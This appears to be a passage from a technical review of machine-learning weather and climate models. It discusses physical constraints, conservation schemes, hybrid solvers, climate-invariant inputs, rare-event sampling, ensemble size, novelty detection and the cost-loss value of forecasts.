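The weight λ is hard to choose. If it is too small, the equation has little effect, but if it is too large, the network may settle on u = 0, which satisfies the equation everywhere but doesn't match the starting wave. Second derivatives also make the loss uneven and therefore slow to minimise, because they multiply a wave of wavenumber k by k². In the squared residual of a diffusion term, an error at k = 10 counts 10,000 times as much as an equal error at k = 1.

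A standard physics-informed neural network must be retrained for each starting state, which makes it impractical for daily forecasts. It also needs equations to train against, and no one has an exact equation for the average effect of clouds in a grid cell. A more practical option is to train an ordinary emulator with an added penalty for violating physical constraints.

Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2019), in *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems*, measured what such a penalty costs. Their network calculates how convection and clouds too small for a climate model's grid move heat and water within a column of air. They trained it on 42 million columns from a simulated ocean-covered planet, with the loss

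L = α × (mean squared violation of four conservation laws) + (1 − α) × (mean squared error).

With α at zero, the network could violate the laws more than a simple linear regression did. Each increase in α reduced the violations but made the predictions less accurate.

A penalty can also target a symptom of unphysical forecasts rather than a violation of a physical law. FastNet, from the Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute, passes information over an internal mesh with points about 2 degrees apart. Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025), in *FastNet*, found traces of that mesh in its forecasts, including a honeycomb pattern in the geostrophic wind around Storm Ciarán, which struck north-western Europe in November 2023. They added the errors in each field's horizontal gradients to the loss. Taking a gradient multiplies each wave's amplitude by its wavenumber, so this gives fine-scale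 errors more weight.

The honeycomb pattern disappeared, even from five-day forecasts. But average errors grew, and at long lead times the forecasts placed the storm well west of its true position. The penalty also had to be included from the start of training. When the researchers added it only during fine-tuning, errors rose quickly, and the pattern faded only after fine-tuning had used about 30% as much training as the entire first phase.

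FastNet 1.1 combines the gradient penalty with two other changes to the training loss. One penalises forecasts that lose fine-scale energy, and the other scores wind speed separately from wind direction. This version also avoided the honeycomb, and its errors were close to those of a version trained on squared error alone. The gradient calculation needs only about 1% more memory. Dunstan and colleagues call the results a proof of principle because they did not search for the best settings.

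### A loss that takes account of how errors fit together

Squared error treats each variable separately. If a forecast makes a storm's central pressure too low, it gets the same score whether its winds are too strong by some amount, which would fit the pressure, or too weak by the same amount, which would not. Suppose that standardised errors in the depth of a low and in its wind speed usually have a correlation of 0.9. Squared error gives the matching pair (1, 1) and the contradictory pair (1, −1) the same penalty of 2. If C is the correlation matrix, the penalty

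eᵀC⁻¹e

is 1.05 for the matching errors and 20 for the contradictory ones.

For a full atmospheric state, such a matrix would have more than a trillion entries. Fan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning More Physically Realistic Dynamics in Machine-Learning Based Weather Forecasting*, avoid computing it by using an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress a state and then reconstruct it. Their autoencoder compresses 69 weather variables about 32-fold into a latent space. Errors in this space are nearly uncorrelated, so a weighted squared error there approximates the full calculation.

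The researchers trained the same forecast model with this latent-space loss and with the ordinary one. With the ordinary loss, forecasts lost 27% of their kinetic energy by day 10 and 41% by day 20. With the latent-space loss, the average shortfall over 30 days was 3.6%. The latent-space version also kept a steady, realistic degree of geostrophic balance, while the other version's varied with lead time.

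The more realistic forecasts were less accurate at long range. For the first five days, the two versions' errors differed by less than 2% for 48 of the 69 variables. At longer lead times, the ordinary loss gave lower errors for every variable, as one would expect if it rewards blurring. The abstract's claim of better long-term skill holds only in comparison with a model trained on single steps.

In one experiment, Fan and colleagues created starting states unlike any in the training data by removing every wave with a wavenumber above 6, which left only the broadest features of the weather. The latent-space version rebuilt a realistic share of fine detail in about 14 days, while the ordinary version stopped at about a quarter of that.

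This is encouraging evidence about the learned dynamics, but the method guarantees nothing in new conditions. The autoencoder learned from ERA5 which errors fit together, and the approximation behind the loss holds only near states like those in ERA5. Fan and colleagues therefore trained the model with the ordinary loss first and switched to the autoencoder-based loss only when its forecasts were close to such states. The second stage also takes more computation, because every forecast must pass through the autoencoder's compression network.

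### Corrections that make the output obey a law

A hard constraint avoids most of the trade-off between accuracy and conservation. In another version of Beucler and colleagues' cloud network, the trainable part calculated all but four of the outputs, and fixed layers then calculated those four from the four conservation laws. The loss covered all the outputs, so training took the fixed layers into account. The network's error was within 3% of the best unconstrained network's, and its outputs satisfied the conservation laws to about one part in 100 billion.

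Such a law restricts only a weighted sum of the errors:

Σ cₖeₖ = 0,

where eₖ is the error in output k and cₖ is its weight in the law. Errors that cancel are still possible. A network can put too much heat at one height and too little at another without changing the total. In the tests, the constrained network predicted the column's combined heating and moistening more accurately, but not each of its components.

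Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Improving AI Weather Prediction Models Using Global Mass and Energy Conservation Schemes*, applied hard constraints to a whole weather model. They adapted FuXi to a 1-degree grid and added four corrections after each six-hour step:

1. Set negative values of water and rain to zero.
2. Adjust the water in the lower atmosphere, beneath the 600 hPa level, until the global mass of dry air equals its starting value.
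3. Multiply rain everywhere by the same factor to close the global water budget. The factor is (E − ΔW)/P, where E is global evaporation, ΔW the growth in stored water and P the uncorrected global rain.
4. Adjust the temperature everywhere so that the atmosphere's total energy changes by the amount that enters minus the amount that leaves.

The order matters because the water adjusted in step 2 is part of both later budgets. In step 4, let γ be the required total energy divided by the forecast total. The corrected temperature is then

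T* = γT + (γ − 1)(L_v q + Φ_s + K)/c_p,

where K is the kinetic energy per kilogram and the other symbols are those of the energy budget. This multiplies the energy of every parcel of air by γ and makes the whole change through its temperature.

Step 2 holds the mass of dry air constant, which also holds the total water constant, because the calculation covers a fixed layer of air (1,000 to 1 hPa) in which the two always add up to the same mass. This prevents drift and does little harm over ten days. But the real atmosphere's water content changes with the seasons and rises by about 7% per degree of warming, so a long climate simulation would need a different rule.

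Sha and colleagues trained FuXi with and without the scheme on data up to 2018 and tested both versions on 2020 and 2021.

| Measure | FuXi without the scheme | FuXi with the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Dry air imbalance | About as large as ERA5's | 80–95% smaller |
| Energy imbalance | Around 10¹⁶ watts | Around 10⁹ watts |
| Daily rain score, days 1 and 2 | About 20% worse than HRES | Slightly worse than HRES |
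| Daily rain score, after day 3 | Worse than HRES | 5–7% better than HRES |
| Fine detail | Lost as lead time grows | Lost equally |
| Training time per pass through the data, single steps | 50 minutes | 60 minutes |

The rain score classes each day as dry, light rain or heavy rain. Without the scheme, FuXi forecast drizzle in places that are usually dry, such as the Sahara and the South Pole. Multiplying rainfall by a global factor can't turn a drizzly day into a dry one, so the improvement must have come from training. False drizzle raises the global total, so the correction reduces rain that was right elsewhere and the loss goes up. Forecasting less drizzle in training avoids this penalty. Adding the scheme to a model that has already been trained would therefore not have the same effect.

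The scheme also improved forecasts of pressure, temperature and wind, mostly from day four onwards. The paper gives typical gains of 5%, and up to 10% for moisture, but these are relative to HRES. The version without the scheme achieved much of the same improvement, so the scheme's own contribution is smaller. Forecasts of heat and radiation leaving the surface or the top of the atmosphere improved by only 0.3–0.5%, which could be chance, since the experiment compares one trained network with the scheme to one without.

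### Three equations for 236 million numbers

A GraphCast state holds about 236 million numbers. Three global budgets give three equations, which can fix three of those numbers once the others are known. The laws in the cloud network are much more restrictive because they apply to each column separately, but they still fix only 4 of just over 200 outputs.

A closed budget can even come with a worse forecast. Consider the rain correction alone, and suppose that over one step global evaporation is 1.00, in any unit, and the water stored in the atmosphere grows by 0.02. Rain should then total 0.98. If the network's raw total is 1.05, the correction multiplies all rain by

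0.98/1.05 = 0.933.

If the network forecasts 60 mm of rain for a storm that drops 100 mm, the correction lowers the forecast to 56 mm. The error grows from 40 to 44 mm, even though the global water budget now closes exactly. The excess that caused this reduction may have been drizzle on the other side of the world. In another step, the correction factor could be above 1 and improve the storm forecast, but that would also depend on rain elsewhere.

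Training with the correction in place reduces this problem in familiar weather, because the network learns to keep its raw total close to the right one. It may not do so in unfamiliar conditions. When Clark and colleagues suddenly quadrupled carbon dioxide in ACE2-SOM, a correction of this kind caused most of the false drop in rainfall. The emulator's output satisfied the law, but the correction had shifted an error from elsewhere in the budget into the rainfall.

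### A solver for the large-scale flow

Equations that apply at every point restrict a forecast far more than global totals do. Google's hybrid model NeuralGCM therefore includes a conventional solver. As Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023) describe in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, the state x of the atmosphere changes according to

dx/dt = D(x) + N(x, F).

The solver D calculates how winds carry heat and moisture around the globe under pressure differences, gravity and the Earth's rotation. It tracks seven quantities: temperature, surface pressure, water vapour, cloud water, cloud ice and two that describe the horizontal wind. The neural network N adds the effects of processes that the solver can't represent, such as cloud formation, radiation and rain. It works on one column of air at a time, with the same weights for every column. Its inputs include the column's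 state and horizontal gradients, and the external conditions F (sunlight, sea surface temperature and sea ice).

During a forecast, the solver takes several short steps while the network's contribution stays fixed. The network then recalculates its contribution, typically every 30 minutes of simulated time. Another learned component converts the ERA5 starting state to the solver's vertical levels, which prevents a burst of false gravity waves at the start of the forecast.

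In earlier hybrids, researchers trained the network separately and then inserted it into a climate model. Small errors in its output changed the flow, which gave the network unfamiliar inputs, and the simulation could drift or break down. Kochkov and colleagues wrote the solver so that training could work backwards through it. They compared whole forecasts with ERA5 and adjusted the network to reduce the final error, lengthening the forecasts from 6 hours to as much as five days as training progressed. The network therefore trained on states that its own errors had helped produce.

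Kochkov and colleagues also tested NeuralGCM and GraphCast on the five years after their training data ended. GraphCast's errors tended to grow with each later year, while NeuralGCM's showed no clear trend. This suggests that the hybrid depends less on the climate of its training period, but the test extends only five years beyond that period.

A solver doesn't guarantee a stable simulation. Kochkov and colleagues started 37 simulations with observed sea surface temperatures, each meant to cover 40 years, and only 22 reached the end. Those 22 followed the observed global warming closely, but the paper's figure leaves out the 15 that failed. The design doesn't guarantee conservation of water and energy either, because the network can add or remove heat and moisture in any column. The network predicts only the net effect on the column, so the original version couldn't separate rain from evaporation.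 That version also underestimated extreme values of rain minus evaporation in the tropics.

Training takes the most compute, which Kasteleyn and colleagues estimate at about six times that needed to train GraphCast or Pangu-Weather. Running the model takes little compute by comparison. On a single chip, the version with a 1.4-degree grid simulates 70,000 days of weather in 24 hours.

The learned part still has to extrapolate when a column of air is warmer or moister than any in ERA5. The original NeuralGCM responded plausibly when the ocean was 1 or 2 °C warmer, but not when it was 4 °C warmer. However, a later version came close to a physics-based model in the 2026 comparison by Henn and colleagues.

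### Inputs that stay familiar in a warmer climate

In the most direct test outside the training data, enforcing conservation laws did not prevent failure. Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Physically-consistent, Data-driven Models of Convection*, tested their cloud networks in a climate 4 °C warmer than the one they had trained on. The unconstrained network, one with a soft penalty and one with hard constraints all failed in the tropics, with errors that included moistening by convection about five times too strong. The hard constraints still kept the budgets closed to within rounding error.

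Their remedy was to give the network relative humidity instead of specific humidity. Warm air can hold more water vapour, so its specific humidity can reach values that never occur in a cooler climate. Relative humidity is the specific humidity divided by the maximum that air can hold at that temperature. Near the ground, air at 80% relative humidity contains about 17 grams of vapour per kilogram at 26 °C and about 21.5 grams at 30 °C. The higher specific humidity may lie outside the network's training data even though 80% relative humidity lies within it.

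*Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (Beucler, Gentine and colleagues, 2021) developed this into three replacements. Relative humidity replaces specific humidity. The buoyancy of a rising plume of air replaces temperature, because convection depends on how warm the plume is compared with its surroundings. The third replacement divides the heat carried by evaporation by how far the air near the surface is from saturation, giving a number that depends mainly on the wind.

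They trained networks on a simulated ocean-covered planet 4 °C cooler than today's climate and tested them on one 4 °C warmer. The table gives the mean squared errors, in W²/m⁴.

| Model and training climate | Error in the cold climate | Error in the warm climate |
|---|---|---|
| Network with ordinary inputs, cold | 172 | 2,167 |
| Linear regression with ordinary inputs, cold | 288 | 759 |
| Network with rescaled inputs, cold | 169 | 422 |
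| Network with ordinary inputs, warm | 386 | 362 |

The network trained on the cold climate with ordinary inputs did almost three times worse in the warm climate than a linear regression. Rescaling the inputs brought it within 17% of a network trained on the warm climate. Most of the improvement came from relative humidity alone. When data from both climates were available, rescaling still improved the results in about 95% of the comparisons.

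Rescaled inputs do not protect against every kind of change. When the researchers moved the cold-trained networks to a simulation with continents, rescaling reduced the error from 1,098 to 297, but the linear regression's error was lower, at 242. Combining rescaling with dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced the networks' error to 224. For networks trained on the warm planet, rescaling alone barely helped with the move to continents.

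Rescaling takes almost no extra computing, but it requires knowing which quantities will keep the same range across climates. Beucler and colleagues chose among candidate replacements by checking how well they carried over from the cold climate to today's, and a developer with observations of only one climate can't make that check. The right choice can also differ between processes. *CERA* (2025), which compares a newer method with these rescaled inputs, leaves out radiative heating because it may need different inputs.

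All these results also come from single predictions with correct inputs. *Navigating the Noise* (2023) points out that in a running climate model, the network's own errors can push its inputs outside the training data even when the climate stays the same.

### Do constraints help with unseen extremes?

Hard constraints are useful wherever small errors accumulate, as in climate simulations of several decades, because they stop the model from leaking mass and energy. They also help with ordinary weather forecasting by reducing false drizzle and improving forecasts after day four.

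There is much less reason to expect physical constraints to improve forecasts of record-breaking events. Constraints rule out some wrong forecasts, but many of those that remain are also wrong. A forecast can be physically consistent and still far too weak, as the Bris forecast was for winds near the centre of storm Poly.

Most tests of constrained weather models report average scores over ordinary years that follow the training period. Hurricane Ian, which reached Category 5 in 2022, was a harder case for FastNet, whose training data ended in 2020. The penalty on lost fine-scale energy made the peak winds more accurate in forecasts from about five days ahead, but the central pressure was still too high. The training data included other strong hurricanes, so Ian was not a new kind of event for the network.

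As of late 2026, no published experiment seems to have removed a class of extreme weather from the training data and compared a constrained model with an unconstrained one. Such an experiment would need four networks of the same design, two with the constraint and two without. One network in each pair would train on all the data, and the other on data without strong tropical cyclones. If the constraint helps with extrapolation, removing the cyclones should worsen the constrained network's forecasts less than the unconstrained network's. If the constraint improves forecasts equally in all conditions, the experiment would show only that it makes a better model of familiar weather.

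## Changing the training and deciding when to rely on a forecast

Developers can also change the data a network learns from, or the score it is trained to optimize, without imposing a physical law. These changes don't guarantee accurate forecasts in new conditions either, so users still need a way to identify doubtful forecasts and a rule for acting on them.

### Adding events that the data lack

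The cheapest change is to give rare events more weight in the training loss,

L = Σ wᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²,

where xᵢ is a starting state, yᵢ the weather that followed and wᵢ the weight. This can help with events that are rare but present. An absent event has no term in the sum, so no choice of weights can affect how the network handles it. Reweighting could not have rescued the FourCastNet networks that Sun and colleagues trained without strong tropical cyclones.

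Weights also distort forecasts of the events they emphasise. If the weights w depend on the outcome Y, the forecast with the lowest loss is E[wY]/E[w] instead of E[Y]. For example, if a storm is equally likely to bring winds of 10 or 30 metres per second, counting the stronger outcome three times as much raises the lowest-loss forecast from 20 to 25. A network trained with the same weights to give probabilities would put the chance of the stronger wind at 75% instead of the true 50%.

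A physics-based model can supply examples that the training data lack. Extra simulations enabled the climate emulator ACE to separate the effects of the ocean from those of carbon dioxide, and adding compressed crystals to the training data made an interatomic potential far more accurate at high pressure. For weather forecasting, Messori and colleagues list training on simulations of warmer climates among the remedies that remain largely untested. A network trained on simulated extremes would also learn the simulation's errors.

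*WIND* (2026) adapts a diffusion model to a warmer climate without retraining it. The researchers warmed the starting state and held the global average at the warmer level throughout the forecast. Without this constraint, the model drifted back towards its training climate and greatly underestimated an extreme event. The method can show how a known event might look in a warmer world, but the user has to supply the amount of warming because the method can't predict it.

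### Steering a simulation towards rare heat

Ordinary simulations produce few extremes, so estimating the probability of a heatwave that occurs once in 1,000 years takes at least 10,000 simulated years. Rare-event sampling saves computing time by concentrating on the runs that are heading for an extreme, but this requires a good way to recognise those runs early.

Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, used a learned emulator for this. They started 400 runs of PlaSim, the simplified climate model, on 2 July and looked for extreme heat in the week from 1 August, over France and over the US Midwest. At set times during July, the program repeated these steps:

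1. The emulator, which had learned from 100 years of PlaSim data, forecasts the August heat from the current state of each run.
2. The program duplicates the most promising runs and ends the least promising ones.
3. It adjusts each run's weight to compensate. If one run becomes four, each copy counts a quarter as much.
4. PlaSim continues the remaining runs until the next check.

The probability that the heat A exceeds a level a is then

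P(A > a) ≈ (1/N) Σ wᵢ 1{Aᵢ > a},

where N is 400, wᵢ is the weight of run i, and the last factor is 1 if that run exceeded a and 0 if it did not.

The emulator only has to rank the runs, because PlaSim produces all the weather. When the emulator simulated 50,000 summers on its own, it gave the wrong frequency even for heat that occurs once a decade. But its rankings were good enough that the 400 steered runs matched a reference set of 50,000 PlaSim runs for heat as rare as once in 50,000 years. 400 ordinary runs were accurate only for heat expected up to about once in 50 years. For 10,000-year events, the method was more than 100 times as efficient on most measures, though over France the gain in the probabilities' precision was closer to tenfold.

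Lancelin and colleagues tested the method only in PlaSim, with a steady climate, and did not examine how closely PlaSim's rare heatwaves resemble real ones. They propose training emulators on the resulting catalogues but have not yet done so. The training data should also include the runs that the program ended early, because a network trained only on the completed runs would overestimate how often promising weather turns into extreme heat.

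### Changing what training rewards

Squared error penalises a misplaced feature twice, once where the forecast puts it and once where it occurs. If a forecast shifts a wave of amplitude A by a phase angle δ, the mean squared error is A²(1 − cos δ), while leaving the wave out gives an error of A²/2. A forecast that shifts the wave by more than 60 degrees, or a sixth of a wavelength, therefore has a larger error than one with no wave. For a wave 500 kilometres long, that is a shift of 83 kilometres.

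*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* calculates this effect at each scale. When a model minimises squared error, the energy missing at a given scale equals the variance that the starting state can't predict. Among ten learned models, the seven trained on squared error lacked energy at wavelengths below about 500 kilometres by day 5 and below about 1,300 kilometres by day 15, despite their different architectures. The three trained on other objectives mostly kept that energy.

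The paper argues from such results that the loss, the training procedure and the data now matter more than the architecture. Its best evidence is an experiment by Subich and colleagues (2025), who trained GraphCast with a loss that scores the strength of each wave separately from its position. This improved the effective resolution from 1,250 to 160 kilometres with the same architecture and data.

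The rest of the evidence is less clear. The three models with the lowest errors at most lead times had different architectures, but they also differed in their data and training. At wavelengths below 800 kilometres, models with similar architectures made more similar errors. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) also favours standard architectures but found that how the weather data was compressed mattered. Forecasts using learned compression were competitive at 6 and 12 hours, but their errors then grew faster than those of forecasts using simple downsampling.

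The argument is weakest for unprecedented events. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* derives a bias of about −αδ for an event that exceeds the training maximum by δ. But the derivation assumes that a network responds too weakly at the edge of its data, which is the point in dispute. The paper then tests the formula on two heatwaves and two cold outbreaks, at places where the observed temperature was extreme. Choosing places by their observed temperature produces a bias that grows with δ even for a perfect mean forecast.

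The measured slopes also varied widely. For AIFS, α was almost zero in the Pacific Northwest heatwave and 0.44 in both cold outbreaks. Aurora's α reached 0.28, although its training data included simulations from CMIP6, an international archive of climate model runs. This is weak evidence against training on simulated data, because Aurora differs from the other models in many other ways.

Developers of diffusion models can also change the noise that the network turns into weather. Student-t noise has a heavier tail than Gaussian noise, and one extra number, ν, controls how heavy it is. With ν = 4, the chance of a value more than five units above zero is 1 in 270, compared with 1 in 3.5 million for Gaussian noise of the same scale. Pandey and colleagues (2024) tried this on detailed US weather data, and their model covered a wider range of extremes, such as strong updraughts. The choice of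 ν is an assumption about the tail, like the choice of the shape γ in extreme-value theory. A heavier tail makes large values easier to generate but adds no information about which starting states lead to them.

Training on a probabilistic score removes the reward for blurring, and learned ensembles have done well on record heat, but this training does not guarantee a better ensemble than a physics-based one. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared wind forecasts from ECMWF's score-trained ensemble and its physics-based IFS ensemble. The raw IFS forecasts were substantially better at every lead time, and the IFS stayed ahead after statistical correction of both.

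### 7,424 forecasts of one summer

Because learned models are fast, researchers can also run far larger ensembles. *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (Risser, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) used one to estimate how much hotter the summer of 2023 could have become. The model, the Spherical Fourier Neural Operator, was trained on ERA5 data up to 2016. For each day from June to August 2023, 29 separately trained copies together produced 7,424 forecasts from slightly different starting states. The analysis used the forecasts for ten days ahead.

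For each grid cell on land, Risser and colleagues took every member's highest temperature of the summer and found the level that 99.9% of members stayed below. The IFS ensemble has only 50 members, so they estimated its 99.9% level by fitting an extreme-value distribution. Over 30.6% of the land, the learned ensemble's level was clearly higher than this estimate, typically by 1 to 3 °C. The largest differences were mainly in the far north, including most of Greenland, but some were in eastern China and northern Africa.

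The learned ensemble also exceeded the observed temperatures, as expected, because the hottest of many simulated versions of a summer will usually be hotter than the one that happened. Even the 50-member IFS ensemble had a higher maximum than ERA5 over 94.2% of the land.

It is harder to establish whether the extra heat could have occurred. Risser and colleagues point out that the ensemble's spread at ten days roughly matches its average error, as it should if the real weather is statistically like one more member. Stations in Greenland have also recorded temperatures like those in the forecasts. The team's main argument is that only 0.6% of observed temperatures fell outside the learned ensemble's range, compared with 5.8% for the IFS ensemble.

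That improvement is smaller than expected for an ensemble of this size. If the real weather behaves like one more member, it exceeds all M members with probability 1/(M + 1). Going from 50 members to 7,424 should then cut the misses by a factor of about 146, but they fell only tenfold. ERA5's summer maximum also exceeded the learned ensemble's 99.9% level over about 2% of the land, compared with the expected 0.1%. A single summer could deviate by chance, but the ensemble may be too cool in some places.

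A low miss rate doesn't show that an ensemble's hottest forecasts are realistic, because an ensemble with some absurdly hot members would miss even fewer observations. When the researchers compared 58 of the learned forecasts with the 50 from the IFS, the two distributions differed over most of the land. After they removed the difference in averages, the distributions were indistinguishable over 97.1% of the land. Where the learned ensemble was hotter, a difference in average temperature may explain part of the excess. The learned model also receives no information about soil moisture, which contributed to the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave.

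A more direct check would be to restart the hottest members in a physics-based model a few days before their peak. If that model also reached such temperatures, the heat would at least be consistent with its equations. Lancelin and colleagues' method avoids the problem because a physics-based model produces every event.

### Pairing learned and physics-based forecasts

Learned models often predict the position of weather systems well but make their peaks too weak, so some forecasters use them to guide a physics-based model. One technique, spectral nudging, adds a term to the equations:

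dx/dt = M(x) + P(x_L − x)/τ.

M is the physics-based model, x is its current state, and x_L is the learned forecast for the same time. P keeps only the largest features, and τ sets how quickly the model must follow them. The physics-based model produces all the finer detail.

Husain and colleagues (2025) steered GEM, Canada's physics-based model, towards GraphCast in this way. Messori and colleagues report that GEM's forecasts improved and kept their fine detail. Su and colleagues (2026) paired China's physics-based global model with FuXi. The combination kept the physics-based model's skill at predicting the intensity of rain and cyclones, and gained from FuXi's skill at predicting cyclone tracks and rainfall patterns.

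Another option is to use a learned forecast at the edges of a regional model, which needs to know what weather is entering its area. Xu and colleagues (2024) did this for the floods of July 2023 in northern China, supplying the regional model WRF with forecasts from Pangu-Weather instead of a US physics-based model. They measured success by the threat score,

hits / (hits + misses + false alarms).

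For rainfall above 400 mm, the forecasts had useful scores up to 8.5 days ahead instead of 3, but this result comes from a single flood.

In these pairings, the physics-based model computes the peak from its equations, so the peak can exceed anything in the learned model's training data. But the large-scale pattern still comes from the learned model, so if that forecast drifts towards the past climate, nudging will make the physics-based model drift too.

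In statistical correction, a learned model adjusts a physics-based forecast. In the studies that Messori and colleagues review, this reduced errors in wind gust forecasts by 47% during storms in the north-eastern United States. At the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing, it reduced HRES's errors by 48% for temperature and 29% for wind speed. Guan and colleagues (2026) corrected forecasts made several weeks ahead by both AIFS and ECMWF's physics-based model. Their system ranked first for every variable and lead time in ECMWF's 2025 real-time competition.

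Most of these studies compare their results with the uncorrected forecast, which is easy to beat, and many of the gains are averaged over ordinary weather as well as extremes. A correction is also fitted to past data, so it can fail outside that data too.

### Warnings at run time

Ideally, a program would detect when a model's inputs were unlike its training data and warn the user. Sanford, Clark and colleagues (2022) built such a detector into a coarse climate model in *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection*. A neural network corrected the model's temperature, humidity and winds in each column of air. If the detector flagged a column as unlike the training data, the program switched off the correction there and used the physics-based model alone.

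They tried two detectors. One checked whether the temperature at each of 79 levels was within its training range. The other measured how close a column x was to selected training columns xᵢ,

s(x) = Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²),

and flagged any column that scored lower than every column in the training data. The weights αᵢ came from fitting the detector, and γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The table gives the errors in a year's average climate.

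| Version | Share of columns without correction | Temperature error, °C | Rain error, mm per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based model alone | 100% | 2.09 | 1.78 |
| Correction everywhere | 0% | Crashed after 38 days | Crashed after 38 days |
| Range check on temperature | 35.7% | 5.15 | 3.57 |
| Distance check on temperature | 40.0% | 1.58 | 1.40 |
| Distance check on temperature and humidity | 50.7% | 1.53 | 1.24 |

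The range check did badly because it can't detect new combinations of familiar values. The distance checks prevented the crash and gave the best simulated climate, but they switched off the correction in 40–51% of columns. Nobody knows how many of those columns were unfamiliar, so Sanford and colleagues could not calculate hit or false-alarm rates.

No published study seems to give such rates for a global weather model either. They matter because serious failures are rare. Suppose 1% of forecasts fail badly, and a detector flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 forecasts, it would flag 9 bad ones and 99 good ones, so 11 out of 12 warnings would be false.

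An unfamiliar input also does not always lead to a bad prediction. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on networks that classify radar images and found that detecting unfamiliar images was no substitute for measuring the networks' accuracy. In weather forecasting, GraphCast predicted the Dubai storm well even though the rainfall was unprecedented locally.

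Disagreement between models is another possible warning sign, since at least one of them must be wrong. Agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, because models can share errors. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* measured how much of the error in the height of the 500 hPa surface was common to its ten learned models. The shared part was about 50% of the variance after one day and 62% after eight, compared with the roughly 10% expected if the errors had been independent.

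The average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.60 after a week. If all M models have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ, averaging their forecasts multiplies the error variance by

ρ + (1 − ρ)/M.

If the errors of ten models have a correlation of 0.60, averaging the models reduces the error variance to 0.64 of a single model's, which is only about as much as averaging 1.6 independent models would. Some shared error is unavoidable, because part of the weather is unpredictable for every model. The comparison included no physics-based model, so we can't tell from it how much adding one would help.

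### When to act on a forecast

Suppose that protecting against an event costs C, and that being caught unprotected costs L. Protection costs C whether or not the event occurs, while doing nothing costs pL on average if p is the event's probability. It is therefore worth protecting when

p > C/L.

If protecting against an event costs 1 and being hit unprotected costs 20, protection is worth buying when the chance of the event is above 5%. Suppose the true chance is 10% but a model gives 3%. The user does nothing and loses 2 on average, when protection would have cost 1. A forecast of 40% would have been less accurate but led to the right choice. An error in the probability causes a wrong decision only if it puts the forecast on the wrong side of the user's threshold.

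Researchers measure the benefit by the relative economic value, which *GenCast* (2023) defines in terms of average expenses:

V = (E_climate − E_forecast) / (E_climate − E_perfect).

E_climate is the expense for someone who knows only how often the event occurs, and E_perfect is the expense with perfect forecasts. A forecast is useful if V is positive. V is highest for users whose ratio C/L equals the event's normal frequency (*Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events*, 2023). For rare events, these users act at very low probabilities, so they need small forecast probabilities to be accurate.

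A single forecast gives every user the same yes or no, which suits few of them. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares a learned single forecast with a learned ensemble on unusually warm weather one day ahead. The single forecast had value for users with cost-loss ratios from 0.06 to 0.56, and the ensemble for those with ratios from 0.01 to 0.71. A user who acts on a 5% chance of such warmth would therefore have gained nothing from the single forecast.

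The cost-loss ratio can also determine which of two single forecasts is better. Suppose that 100 heatwaves occur. Model A catches 80 of them and raises 70 false alarms, while model B catches 40 and raises 10. The total expenses are

A: 150C + 20L

B: 50C + 60L.

Model A is cheaper if C/L is below 0.4, and model B is cheaper above that.

Olivetti, Messori and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility package for Assessing The Real-World Economic Value Of Weather Forecasts*, found this pattern in five-day forecasts for some southern European cities between March 2024 and March 2025. HRES behaved like model A and AIFS like model B. In the cost-loss model, a false alarm wastes C and a miss adds L − C, so false alarms count for more than misses when C/L is above one half. Biegert and colleagues found that learned models generally ranked higher under those conditions.

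The framework in *From Forecast Skill to Forecast Value* (Olivetti, Messori and colleagues, 2026) also allows for losses that compound after repeated misses and for users who lose trust after repeated false alarms. These assumptions often changed the conclusions substantially. A year of data contains few extremes for any one city, so the results are more useful as a guide to method than as a ranking of the two models.

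### What weather centres do

Weather centres run learned models alongside physics-based ones. ECMWF's *Newsletter No 187* (2026) presents AIFS v2 and the latest IFS upgrade as parts of one forecasting system. AIFS still needs the IFS for its starting states.

To trust a model, forecasters want physically plausible maps with recognisable weather patterns as well as good average scores, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*. The paper therefore adds case studies. One is the snowstorm that hit the US Gulf Coast in January 2025, which AIFS predicted ten days ahead, earlier than the IFS did. The paper describes the storm as far outside the training data, but heavy snow is common farther north, so the success may be another case of translocation.

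No centre seems to have published a standard that a learned model must meet on unprecedented weather. Messori and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for events within and beyond the training range, starting all models from the same analysis, and scoring them against independent observations such as station data. At ECMWF, *Forecasting extremes* (Gascón, Haiden and Vannière, 2026) compares what AIFS and a kilometre-scale version of the IFS can and can't do.

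Users have to decide what to do when physics-based and learned models disagree. One option is to pool the members of both ensembles, as NOAA's hybrid ensemble does. If a physics-based ensemble gives a 10% chance of record heat and a learned one of the same size gives 3%, the pooled chance is 6.5%, which is enough to justify protection for someone whose threshold is 5%.
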